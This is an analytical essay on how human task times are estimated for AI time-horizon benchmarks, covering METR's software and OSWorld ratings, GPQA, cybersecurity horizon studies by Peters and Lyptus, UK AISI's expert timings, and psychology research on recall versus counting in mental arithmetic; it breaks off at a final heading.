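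The success rate applies only to the benchmark as a whole. It equals 267 out of 369, which suggests that the students' score counts one attempt per task. If so, the observed success rate for each task is either 0 or 100%, and the formula is undefined for a failed task. A researcher can only divide every time by 0.72, which makes the same adjustment for a task that nearly everyone can do as for one that hardly anyone can. Thirty of the tasks are impossible because they ask for features that don't exist, so their times measure how long a student searched before concluding that the task couldn't be done.

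The ratings are still good enough to show a large gap between models' horizons on *OSWorld* and on software tasks. According to Epoch AI, the best system in 2025 solved 42.5% of *OSWorld* when the best models had software horizons of about an hour. With METR's slope of 0.86 and every task rated at 155 seconds, that score corresponds to a horizon of about 109 seconds, roughly 33 times shorter than an hour. Rating every task at the unadjusted 112 seconds instead gives a horizon of 79 seconds, about 45 times shorter. Kwa estimates the gap at a factor of 40 to 100 and attributes it partly to models' poor perception of what is on the screen.

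### Experts' annotations on GPQA

For GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Kwa took the human times from the annotations of many experts, so one person's speed doesn't distort the whole scale, as it can with MATH. The experts also had the right background. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the right field got 65% of the questions right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access.

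Annotated times are less precise than clocked times. An expert who writes down a time after finishing probably rounds it, and may include time spent checking whether the question was sound.

The success rates are harder to use. Researchers usually test models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes these as the questions that both expert annotators got right and most non-experts got wrong. By that definition, the annotators' success rate on Diamond is 100%, so dividing by it changes nothing. But if each expert has a 65% chance of answering a question correctly, both will do so 42% of the time. The question can then enter Diamond with a recorded success rate of 100%, which makes its rating too short by a factor of about 1.5.

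Guessing also distorts the adjustment, because each GPQA question has four options. Dividing the non-experts' 30 minutes by their success rate of 0.34 gives 88 minutes. But if the people who didn't know the answer guessed, only about 12% really solved the question, and the success-adjusted time is closer to four hours. Someone who clicks an option at random after 5 seconds has a success-adjusted time of 20 seconds on any question, however hard. The formula assumes that someone can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Guessing hardly matters on AIME, where a random guess is right once in a thousand times.

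### Benchmarks where human time predicts little

Kwa cautioned that his ratings outside software were less accurate than METR's because he had less data. He also found that the horizon makes little sense on some benchmarks, because models didn't do worse on the tasks that take people longer.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa would have expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and in January 2026 he still didn't know why it failed to predict success. The lack of correlation could mean that price is a poor measure of time or that time is a poor measure of difficulty on these jobs.

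Video-MME, a set of questions about videos of up to an hour, has a similar problem. Kwa at first used the length of the video as the human time. A reader objected that people can skip to the relevant part, and Kwa agreed. He estimated that a person with a searchable transcript could answer one question about a 30- to 60-minute video in about 3 minutes. Models' accuracy also hardly varied with the length of the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon nevertheless came out at about 80 minutes, longer than any video in the set.

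METR's formula shows how such numbers arise. METR (2026) fits a separate slope β for each model. Rearranging the curve gives the horizon of a model that solves a share *p* of questions with human time *t*:

$$\ln h = \ln t + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When human time barely predicts success, β is close to zero and the last term becomes huge. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of three-minute questions. Its horizon is 8 minutes with a slope of 0.86 and about three and a half hours with a slope of 0.2. A model that solves 30% of the same questions has a horizon of 67 seconds with the steeper slope and 2.6 seconds with the flatter one. When a benchmark's link to human time is weak, the horizon therefore mostly reflects whether the model scores above or below 50%.

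The success adjustment can hide a weak link of this kind. The logarithm of *T*/*p* is ln *T* − ln *p*, so each rating partly reflects how often people fail. In the AIME illustration, a little over a third of the logarithmic range between the shortest and the longest problem comes from the assumed success rates. Models tend to fail the problems that people fail, so they would probably do worse on problems with long success-adjusted times even if solve time alone did not predict their success. Before calling the result a time horizon, a researcher can fit the curve once with *T* and once with *T*/*p* to check whether the slope remains when *T* is used alone.

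## Terminal commands with estimated times

Kwa could infer times for AIME problems because the contest has a time limit. Most short tasks have no limit, so researchers who can't time them all make anchored estimates from the few they do time. Sean Peters used this method in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (July 2025) for commands typed into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. Peters, a software engineer, was repeating METR's study for cybersecurity as a self-funded hobby project.

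### Where the times came from

Peters combined five benchmarks so that the set would contain tasks short enough for GPT-2 and long enough for the models of 2025:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human times | Origin of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1–30 s | Peters timed a subset and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 s–4 min | Estimated with help from Claude Opus 4 |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 s–10 min | Estimated with help from Claude Opus 4 |
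| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 min–6 h | Estimated with help from Claude Opus 4 |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 min–25 h | Time of the first team to solve it in a contest |

At least 312 of the 552 tasks therefore have a time that nobody observed. Peters doesn't give the number of CyBashBench items he timed.

He wrote CyBashBench because he had no other tasks of a few seconds. The items come in six formats. Depending on the format, the person types a whole command from an English description, finishes a command, fills in one missing part, or picks from four options. For example, the command to show the last 20 lines of a file called app.log is "tail -n 20 app.log". Typing it takes 19 keystrokes with Enter, or about 5.3 seconds at Kieras's 0.28 seconds per key. Choosing it from a list takes 1.3 seconds of pointing and clicking, and typing only the missing "-n" takes less than a second. The person needs nearly the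 same knowledge each time, so much of the difference between a 1-second and a 6-second item may be typing.

Peters also doesn't say whether the times include reading. The times for the shortest items can hardly include it, because at 238 words per minute a person reads only four words in a second.

NL2Bash pairs English descriptions with Bash terminal commands. Peters estimated the times of some tasks himself to set anchors, had Claude Opus 4 estimate a subset, reviewed its answers, and repeated this until he had covered the whole set. So the anchors were guesses too, unlike those for CyBashBench. Developers of software that predicts examination times can check it against candidates' recorded times, but Peters had no recorded times for these tasks. He could only compare Claude's estimates with his own sense of how long a command takes, and those estimates were already based on his anchors.

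### Peters's reasons and his doubts

Peters wanted real baselines but couldn't get them. He had hoped to collect submission times from the websites of old security contests, but most of the sites were gone or inaccessible, and the people behind the contest datasets didn't reply.

Peters also argued that estimates could work on very short tasks. According to research on speeded tests, experts do a task faster the more often they have done it, until it becomes automatic. He therefore limited CyBashBench to tasks that security experts would plausibly do often, applying this limit more strictly to shorter items. Automatic actions tend to be consistent as well as quick, so estimates of their times have less room for error.

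This is a good reason to expect small errors for people who have had the practice. But Peters isn't a security professional, and he had no record of experts' work when he judged what they do often. One practitioner may type a command every day that another looks up twice a year. An estimate of 4 seconds would be right for the first but not for the second, who might need 40.

Peters lists the time estimates first among the study's limitations. He thinks a security professional would have improved them significantly, and says he relied heavily on AI for longer, more complex tasks. He was more confident in the estimates for short tasks, where he could type the command himself.

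### How an error in an anchor spreads

Someone who makes an anchored estimate judges how long a command takes relative to one already timed, the anchor. If the command looks about twice as long as an anchor timed at 4 seconds, it gets 8 seconds. But if the typical practitioner needs 6 seconds for the anchor, the command should get 12, so the estimate is a third too low even though the ratio is correct.

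The rating of task *i* can be written as

$$\ln \hat t_i = \ln t_i + a + e_i$$

where *t* is the time a typical practitioner needs, *a* is the error that all the estimates inherit from the anchors, and *e* is the error of the individual guess. If each of 200 guesses is typically wrong by a factor of 2, their average is off by only about 5%, since 0.69/√200 ≈ 0.05. The shared error stays, as it does when the same few people time a whole benchmark, so a model with a true horizon of 12 seconds would come out at 8.

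A shared error doesn't change the trend, but guessing too close to the anchor does, whether people or models do the guessing. Suppose the anchor takes 8 seconds and every guess is only half as far from it as it should be on a logarithmic scale. A 2-second command then gets a rating of 4 seconds, and a 32-second command gets 16. If the true horizon grew from 2 to 32 seconds over a series of models, it would seem to have grown from 4 to 16, which is two doublings instead of four. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of bunching in language models' estimates.

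### Winning teams as anchors

For InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF, which consist of contest puzzles, Peters used tasks from Cybench as references. *Cybench* (2024) takes its 40 tasks from four security contests and measures their difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the first team took. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Peters rated some InterCode-CTF tasks at 10 seconds, which extended the scale to a twelfth of his shortest reference time.

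A first solve time is the fastest time of any team, so a typical expert would take longer. As a rough estimate, if solve times are lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale, as in the examination example, the fastest of 20 solvers takes about a quarter of the typical time and the fastest of 1,000 about a tenth. The contests in Cybench drew between several hundred and several thousand teams, though many teams probably never attempted a given task.

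Contest conditions can also make a first solve time too long. Teams may work on other tasks first while the clock runs. They can also split up, so the recorded time may cover the work of several people at once.

Peters agreed with the reader. He had found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of about 6 minutes, a tenth of METR's figure for software. He thought the first solve times could explain a significant part of the gap. Six minutes is within the range of the InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF tasks, whose ratings all depend on first solve times.

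Peters, a software engineer, based the CyBashBench estimates on his own timings, while the longer times on his scale come from winning teams. If he was slower than a practised security expert, the short ratings are too long and the long ones too short, so the scale covers too narrow a range.

### Ten security professionals

In November 2025, Peters and Jack Payne announced an extension of the study. They planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile these with first solve times where available. The work led to Lyptus Research, a nonprofit in Australia, which published its results in 2026. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, his report to his funders, Peters says the new study relied on ten security practitioners.

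Short descriptions of the study differ on what the ten professionals contributed. In *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, an advertisement for paid participants, Lyptus Research asked for "real-world time data" on tasks matched to people's skills. In *Import AI 452*, Clark (2026) describes 291 tasks with transcripts of completed attempts and time estimates "calibrated by" the ten. Most likely, the professionals were timed on some of the tasks, and the times for the others are estimates adjusted to fit those results. Timing every task even once would have required about 29 tasks per person, many of them lasting hours. None of these descriptions gives the number of tasks in each group or how far the recorded times differed from the estimates.

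Those two numbers would determine how much the professionals improved the ratings. Suppose they timed 40 tasks and took 1.5 times as long as estimated on average, and the natural logarithm of the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.8 across tasks. Multiplying the other 251 estimates by 1.5 would remove the shared error to within about 13%, since 0.8/√40 ≈ 0.13, but each estimate would still typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.2. The correction also works only if the 40 timed tasks resemble the others, but professionals who choose tasks that match their skills may be faster on those than on the rest.

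*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, gives ranges that suggest large changes. It puts the longest CyBashBench task at 5.6 minutes, compared with 30 seconds in Peters's version, and the longest NL2Bash task at 18.3 minutes, compared with 4. The shortest tasks rise from 1 second to 5 in CyBashBench and from 4 seconds to 9.5 in NL2Bash. Lyptus used about half as many tasks as Peters, and dropping tasks can raise a set's shortest time but not its longest. Unless Lyptus added new tasks, it must have raised the estimate for at least one command from 30 seconds or less to more than five minutes. The typical change was probably much smaller, because a single unusual rating can move the end of a range. An unsigned summary is also weak evidence for exact figures.

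The horizon of the oldest model, GPT-2, also changed a great deal. Peters found that horizons had doubled about every five months since 2019. Over five and a half years, that multiplies a horizon by roughly 10,000, so a trend line that reaches 6 minutes in mid-2025 must start at about 0.04 seconds for GPT-2. This figure comes from extending the curve far below the easiest task, and it is too short for a person to do anything useful at a terminal. In the chart with The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-2 is at about 30 seconds, and the doubling time since 2019 is 9.8 months. METR's figure for GPT-2 is 2 seconds.

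The two cybersecurity studies differ by a factor of several hundred, which longer ratings alone can't explain. Lyptus also changed the tasks, and Peters and Payne had planned to revise the prompts and run each model several times. Still, such a large gap is a reason not to read much into any horizon of a few seconds on these benchmarks. For models released since 2024, whose horizons are well within the tasks' range, Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months is close to Peters's five months.

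### METR's check on the easiest repairs

Kwa and colleagues at METR compared estimated with recorded times on longer tasks, the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had sorted the repairs into four groups by how long they should take, the shortest being under 15 minutes. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs from that group. Two repairs from the one-to-four-hour group each took between two and three hours, within the estimated range.

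Kwa and colleagues estimated a time for each group by taking the geometric mean of its limits. For the easiest group they report 3.9 minutes, so they seem to have used limits of 1 and 15 minutes (√(1 × 15) ≈ 3.9). The geometric mean of the four recorded times is 32.9 minutes, 8.4 times as long. The ratio is partly due to the 1-minute lower limit, which the annotators never gave. But the estimate would be too low with any lower limit, because three of the four contractors took longer than the upper limit of 15 minutes.

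The geometric mean is uncertain because it comes from only four repairs, whose times vary widely. The standard deviation of the log times is about 1.07, so the geometric mean has a standard error of a factor of 1.7. This gives a plausible range of about 19 to 56 minutes, all of it above the group's limit.

Underestimating only the short tasks widens the range of estimated times, whereas guesses that bunch around an anchor narrow it. Weaker models solve mostly the easy repairs, so their horizons come out much too short. On METR's own tasks, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes and o1 had one of 39 minutes, about six times as long. With the annotators' times on SWE-bench Verified, the horizons were 50 seconds and 51 minutes, more than sixty times as long. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, half of what Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models on their own tasks.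 They suggest the underestimated easy repairs as a possible reason.

### Maintainers and contractors

Not knowing the code may explain much of this gap, as it did when contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to repair METR's own software. These are the times for the individual repairs:

| Repair | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min |
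| Change a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

The ratios vary by a factor of three, but the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes. With only four repairs this could be a coincidence, but we would expect it if contractors spent a roughly fixed amount of time finding their way around the code. Adding 80 minutes multiplies the time of a 5-minute repair by 17 and that of an eight-hour repair by less than 1.2. A fixed addition would also explain why the annotators' estimates were too low for the easiest repairs and about right for the longer ones.

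The 113 minutes probably understate the gap. Maintainers graded the work, and that contractor's solution still needed changes before they could accept it.

Terminal commands don't require knowledge of a large program, but looking up a forgotten option adds a fixed delay of perhaps 30 seconds. If the command takes 3 seconds to type, one competent person can take 11 times as long as another.

Model performance matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For example, models failed all 30 attempts to add comments that took a maintainer less than five minutes. This is some evidence for rating tasks by how long they take people who lack background knowledge. The match isn't exact, because contractors got stuck on tools they didn't know, while models knew the tools but struggled with the rest of the code.

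### Estimating badly and imagining someone else

An estimate can differ from a recorded time because the estimator judged badly, or because the estimator had a different person in mind. The ratio splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{recorded time}} = \frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{time of the imagined person}} \times \frac{\text{time of the imagined person}}{\text{recorded time}}$$

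Only the first factor is bias in estimating. For the easiest SWE-bench Verified repairs, the left side is 3.9/32.9 ≈ 0.12. The annotators imagined an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, but Kwa and colleagues timed people with none. If the imagined engineer works twice as fast as a contractor, the second factor is 0.5 and the first is 0.24, so the annotators guessed about a quarter of the right time. If the engineer is 8.4 times as fast, which is within the range METR found for its maintainers, the annotators made no error. METR didn't time anyone with a few hours' experience, so we can't tell from its data which is closer.

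The times in Peters's study describe at least three different kinds of people. He estimated short commands for a security expert who has practised them, based his anchors on his own typing, and used the fastest teams in a contest for longer tasks. Hiring professionals to make the estimates fixes only part of this, because two professionals may imagine different colleagues doing the task.

A cleaner test is to have each person estimate their own time and then do the task, so that differences between people can't explain the gap between the two times. But someone who reads a task closely enough to estimate it gets a head start, and for a command that takes a few seconds, they could do most of the work in advance. One way to avoid this is to split the commands into two sets at random and have people estimate their times on one set and do the other.

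### How the UK AI Security Institute assigns times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives each of its cybersecurity test tasks a time that an expert would need. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI warns that the estimates may be too high or too low, that other experts might have been faster or slower than those it timed, and that it has only a few baselines for its six longest tasks. It still prefers human times to other measures of difficulty because it considers them more objective.

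Letting experts estimate tasks in their own field avoids Peters's main difficulty. AISI could usefully check the experts' estimates against recorded times on the third of the tasks that have been timed, but it doesn't report such a comparison. Errors in the estimates could change its results considerably. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. If the estimated times were all half as long as they should be, and estimated and timed tasks were spread evenly over the range of difficulty, the correct figure would be about 25 minutes.

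## Mental arithmetic as recall or step-by-step work

A person who takes four seconds to type a terminal command may be recalling it or working it out, so the time alone doesn't show whether they did any reasoning. Psychologists have been trying to tell recall from step-by-step work since the 1960s. Much of their evidence comes from single-digit sums, the easiest of which adults answer in under a second.

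### Counting up from the larger number

People take longer to solve 4 + 3 than 2 + 1, and longer still to solve 8 + 6. Psychologists call this the problem-size effect. They study it mainly through response times because people get few easy sums wrong. Even the first graders in *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts* made too few errors for a systematic analysis.

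Groen and Parkman (1972) explained the effect by counting. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, describe their experiment, in which first graders saw sums no larger than 5 + 4 and pressed a button for the answer. The smaller of the two numbers predicted the children's times best. Groen and Parkman concluded that the children started from the larger number and counted up by ones, so that a child given 2 + 4 would think "4, 5, 6". This is the min model:

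$$T = a + b \cdot \min(x, y)$$

Here *x* and *y* are the two numbers, *b* is the time per count, and *a* is the time for everything else, such as reading the sum and pressing the button. The estimate of *b* was 410 milliseconds, so 5 + 4 should take about 1.2 seconds longer than 5 + 1, and 7 + 1 should take no longer than 3 + 1. Doubles such as 3 + 3 didn't fit this pattern. Children answered them faster, and larger doubles didn't seem to take longer, so Groen and Parkman suggested that children remembered those answers.

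In adults, each extra unit added only 20 milliseconds to solve times. Counting at that rate would mean getting through fifty numbers a second, which Groen and Parkman considered implausible. They proposed that adults normally recall the answer and count only when recall fails, on about 5% of trials. If adults count as slowly as first graders, at 410 milliseconds per unit, and the other trials add nothing, the average is 0.05 × 410 ≈ 20 milliseconds per unit. The 20 milliseconds would then be an average of many answers that involved no counting and a few that involved slow counting, rather than the time anyone took to count one unit.

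Ashcraft and Battaglia (1978) rejected counting altogether because the square of the sum predicted adults' times best, and counting at a steady speed can't produce a curve like that. They suggested that people search a table of answers in memory, where larger sums take longer to find. Later researchers added that schoolbooks contain fewer large sums, and that large sums bring more wrong answers to mind because children make more mistakes on them. But Ashcraft and Battaglia tested only 12 people. Barrouillet and Thevenot also point out that the sum and its square had a correlation of 0.966 in that experiment, which makes it very hard to tell a straight line from a curve.

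### Five methods behind one average

The min model, in which people add by counting up from the larger number, turned out to be wrong even for children. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, describes an experiment he had published the year before, in which he timed young children on simple sums and asked how they found each answer. The children reported using other methods too, but their average times still rose steadily with the smaller number, as in earlier studies. From the times alone, he would have concluded that they always counted up from the larger number.

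The children reported five different methods, and most used at least three. They counted up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. Recalling the answer and counting from one were also common. Their solve times supported these reports. The min model explained 86% of the variation in times on trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, but less than 40% for every other method.

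The average misled researchers partly because children choose a method to suit the sum. They tend to recall answers when both numbers are small and to count from one when both are large. An invented example shows what this does to the average time:

| Sum | Recalled in 2 s | Counted up | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 | 60% | 40%, in 4 s | 2.8 s |
| 5 + 4 | 20% | 80%, in 6 s | 5.2 s |

Counting takes one second per step here, because two extra counts add two seconds. The average solve times differ by 2.4 seconds, which would suggest 1.2 seconds per step. That estimate is too high because children also recall the larger sum less often, so they count more often. In Groen and Parkman's explanation of the adult data, averaging in recalled answers instead makes counting look twenty times faster than it is.

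In Siegler's computer simulation of how children choose a method for solving arithmetic problems, one option is to recall the answer. If the recalled answer is too weakly associated with the problem, the simulated child rejects it and chooses again, perhaps counting this time. If real children do the same, the time recorded for a counted answer can include a failed attempt at recall.

### How adults say they add

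*Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* gives the usual account of how children's arithmetic changes with age. Up to the age of nine, at least half of children still clearly count to solve small sums. After ten, most say they remember the answers, presumably because they have worked them out so many times.

Adults recall the answers to some single-digit sums and work out others step by step. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) gave 16 adults all 100 sums of two numbers from 0 to 9 and asked how they had solved each one. According to Barrouillet and Thevenot's review, the adults reported recall on more than 80% of the small sums but on only 47% of sums above 10, excluding doubles. They worked out the rest, for example by turning 6 + 7 into 6 + 6 + 1. LeFevre and colleagues concluded that these slower methods are the main cause of the problem-size effect,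 in which larger sums take longer to solve. Sixteen people are too few to establish a precise percentage for adults in general, but the difference between small and large sums is wide.

The way a sum is presented can also affect whether people recall the answer or work it out. Metcalfe (2010) found that the problem-size effect was larger when people heard sums than when they saw them in digits, and concluded that hearing a sum makes people more likely to work it out. Practice on some sums written in words, such as "three + four" and "six + nine", also led people to report using recall more often on new combinations of the same numbers, such as "four + six". The time needed to solve a short calculation can therefore depend on whether its numbers are given as digits or words, even after subtracting reading time.

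All these percentages depend on people knowing how they found an answer. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) questioned whether such reports are valid. Siegler's own work gives one reason for doubt. He and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds seven sums a day for about 30 sessions, to watch them discover that they could count up from the larger number. Seven of the nine children did, but some of them said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. Reports can therefore match solve times well on average and still be wrong about a particular answer.

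*Retrieval or non-retrieval strategies in mental addition* (2007) describes a test that doesn't rely on self-reports. People either add two numbers or compare them, and then decide whether another number was one of the two. Working out a sum takes time and attention, so the original numbers fade from memory and should be harder to recognise after adding than after comparing. If people recall the sum instead, the numbers should be equally easy to recognise after either task. Other psychologists have challenged this inference too.

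### Counting too fast to notice

Some psychologists think that adults may count even when they are sure they remembered. Fayol and Thevenot (2012) found that people solved additions and subtractions, but not multiplications, faster when the operation sign appeared 150 milliseconds before the numbers. A person can't recall the answer to a sum before seeing the numbers, but they might get ready to carry out a procedure. Fayol and Thevenot concluded that adults solve small sums by a fast, practised form of counting. Seeing the sign early didn't help with doubles, which fits the view that people remember those.

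Barrouillet and Thevenot looked for the same thing in the times of 91 students, who each solved all 16 sums of two numbers from 1 to 4 six times. These sums are so easy that most researchers assume adults simply remember them. Leaving out doubles, times still rose by about 20 milliseconds for each unit added to the sum. The average went from 673 milliseconds for 2 + 1 to 768 for 2 + 4. Barrouillet and Thevenot then checked whether each student slowed down by more than 5 milliseconds per unit for either number:

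| What slowed the student down | Students | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither number | 15 | 629 ms |
| One of the numbers | 32 | 694 ms |
| Both numbers | 44 | 761 ms |

They concluded that fewer than 20% of the students relied on recall, while the others rapidly moved along something like a mental number line. That percentage is probably too low, because with six answers per sum, a student who always recalled the answer could easily exceed the 5-millisecond limit by chance.

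The students also differed in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. In one test of it, they saw three letters and had to shift each by the same number of places in the alphabet, so that D − 2 becomes B. The students with the best working memory slowed down by 8 milliseconds for each unit increase in the sum, compared with 26 for those with the worst. Barrouillet and Thevenot suggest that good working memory helps children connect addition problems with their answers, so they remember more of the answers.

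Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, argue that people mistake this fast counting for memory. Of their 90 participants, 51 said they had remembered the answer to every one of the smallest sums (the analysis left out doubles), but their times still rose by 46 milliseconds per unit. Chen and Campbell (2018) reviewed the evidence and saw no reason to abandon the idea that adults recall small sums. Critics of fast counting argue that a model in which similar sums interfere with each other in memory predicts these times very well. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, replied that Chen and Campbell had left out some of the sums that matter for the argument.

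Researchers still disagreed in 2025 about whether adults recall answers or count to them very quickly. Solve times alone are unlikely to settle the question, since both accounts can explain a slight rise with problem size. The answer makes almost no difference to a solve time, because three extra units add only 60 to 140 milliseconds, less than an average typist's gap between two keypresses. It matters more for inferring from a solve time how many steps a person carried out one after another. A first grader gets through about 24 counts in ten seconds, while an adult taking 20 milliseconds per count would get through 500. If fast counting is real, the same number of seconds can contain very different amounts of serial work.

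### Working out 23 × 17

Few people know the product of 23 and 17, so most have to work it out. One common way takes five steps:

| Step | Calculation | Earlier results it needs | Results to hold in mind afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 × 10 = 230 | none | 230 |
| 2 | 20 × 7 = 140 | none | 230, 140 |
| 3 | 3 × 7 = 21 | none | 230, 140, 21 |
| 4 | 140 + 21 = 161 | 140 and 21 | 230, 161 |
| 5 | 230 + 161 = 391 | 230 and 161 | 391 |

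A person can recall the answers to steps 2 and 3 from the multiplication table, so even this calculation combines recall with procedure. Most of the difficulty is in working memory, because the person has to remember 230 and the original numbers during the next three steps. If they forget 230, they have to calculate it again, which adds to the solve time.

People generally do these five steps one at a time, but the first three don't depend on each other, so a network that can do many calculations in parallel could do them at once. The longest chain of dependent steps has only three: 20 × 7, then 161, then 391.

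Multiplying 23 by 17 takes less work for someone who notices that the numbers are 20 + 3 and 20 − 3, so the product is 20² − 3² = 400 − 9 = 391. They have to remember an algebra rule and two easy squares, and have little to hold in mind.

Some people may simply know that 17 × 23 is 391. Adults can learn such products with practice. In *The Obligatory Activation of Practiced Complex Multiplication Facts*, Tronsky had people practise problems such as 4 × 17, then showed them two numbers and asked whether a third matched either of them. The task doesn't involve multiplying, but people are slower to reject 12 after seeing 4 and 3 because the product comes to mind involuntarily. Tronsky found that practised products of larger numbers come to mind in the same way.

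People don't always know in advance whether they will remember an answer. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing*, participants practised products such as 23 × 27 and had to judge quickly, before answering, whether they could recall each one or would have to calculate it. Their judgment depended on how familiar the numbers in the question were, not on whether they knew the answer. In experiments of this kind, people initially took roughly ten seconds to calculate a product, but under two seconds to recall one.

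Both times are correct solve times for the same problem. The ten seconds mostly reflect multiplying and keeping track of intermediate results, while the two seconds reflect reading the question, remembering a fact and giving the answer. If three out of four baseliners take 10 seconds and one remembers the answer in 1.5, the geometric mean is 6.2 seconds. With two of each, it is 3.9 seconds, and nobody took either of those times. Adding more baseliners doesn't fix this, because the average then settles on a number that depends on the share of people who know the product.

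Examiners study differences in speed between solvers who may do the same work at different rates, but a person who already knows the product of 23 × 17 skips the work. With the slope of 0.86 estimated earlier for METR's curves, a model with a time horizon of 4 seconds should succeed on 31% of 10-second problems and 70% of 1.5-second problems. Which prediction is better for 23 × 17 depends on whether the model has memorised the product, and we can't learn that from human solve times.

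### Problems that take a minute or more

People rarely know the whole answer to a problem that takes others a minute unless they have seen it before, but they recall some of the steps and work out others. In the earlier example about a school's pencils, a solver had about 27 seconds for five calculations, or a little over 5 seconds each on average. Most adults know that 3 × 12 is 36 but need several steps to work out 14 × 24. The times might be 12 seconds for 14 × 24, 1 second for 3 × 12, and 14 seconds for the other three together. Someone who has memorised 14 × 24 might need 16 seconds for all five instead of 27.

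In contest mathematics, people can also save time by remembering a method, as with 20² − 3². An experienced competitor may recognise the type of problem immediately and spend the minute on calculation. A newcomer may spend fifty seconds on approaches that fail and ten on one that works. Little of the newcomer's minute is serial work that the solution needs, since other people could have tried the failed approaches at the same time. At five seconds per step, a minute allows about twelve steps in a row, but we can't tell from the time alone whether the problem requires that many.

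Letting people use paper also changes what solve times measure. A person who writes down an intermediate result such as 230 no longer has to remember it, and longer calculations quickly exceed what most people can hold in mind. Paper helps people in roughly the way a chain of thought helps a model, so people working without paper are a closer match for a model that gives only its answer. Researchers should at least report whether baseliners could write things down.

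It would also help to ask baseliners after each problem whether they remembered the answer or worked it out. The objections to such reports are strongest for sums that take less than a second, because people may not notice a few quick counts. Someone who has just spent ten seconds multiplying 23 by 17 is much less likely to think they remembered the answer. Researchers could use these reports to publish separate times for recalled and worked-out answers.

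They could also time a second group on the same kind of problem with less familiar numbers. For example, 27 × 13 = 351 can be solved in the same five steps as 23 × 17, or as 20² − 7², but people who know 23 × 17 by heart probably won't know this product too. If both versions take about the same time, few people probably recalled the answer. If the unfamiliar version takes clearly longer, that suggests the original rating partly measured memory, though some pairs of numbers are also harder to multiply than others.

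## Human response times compared with models' reasoning tokens

Researchers can't tell from response time alone whether a person worked through a problem or remembered the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, whose length can be counted in tokens. If these models write more on the questions that take people longer, human time may be a fair measure of how much reasoning a question needs.

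In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people's response times on seven tasks with the number of tokens that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. They repeated the comparison with five other open models.

### Seven tasks

| Task | Questions | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, in digits or in words (two tasks) | 168 | 60 |
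| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning (A is above B, B is above C) | 84 | 310 |
| Judging causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |
| ARC puzzles | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

The ARC figures come from Wang's reanalysis of the same data. The other figures come from *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026). The two Wangs are different people.

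Within a task, the correlation between reasoning tokens and human response time averaged 0.57. Across the seven task averages, it was 0.97. The second number is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven widely spaced points, and almost any measure of size would rank a two-number sum below an ARC puzzle. The McGovern Institute, where the research took place, announced that the kinds of problems that need the most processing from models are "the very same" ones that people take their time with. That is fair for kinds of problems, but among individual questions of one kind, a correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human time.

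Reading time may account for some of that third. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* tested this on a new task with 120 people and 160 questions. Each question gives the beginning and end of a very short story and two possible explanations. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair and "they" had to make something seem like part of the act; the better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. The average question has 33.5 words, which take about 8 seconds to read at 238 words per minute. People took 9.2 minutes on average for the whole session of 40 questions, so they spent at most 14 seconds on each question, and probably more than half of that time reading.

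Models' reasoning token counts do correlate with human solve times, but only loosely among questions of the same kind. After controlling for question length, the correlations for seven reasoning models range from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-R1's correlation is 0.33, which explains about 11% of the remaining variation. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning and was only told to think step by step, reached 0.20, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Averaging 25 runs raised one model's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so part of the weakness comes from noise in the token counts.

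### Shared difficulty or shared serial work

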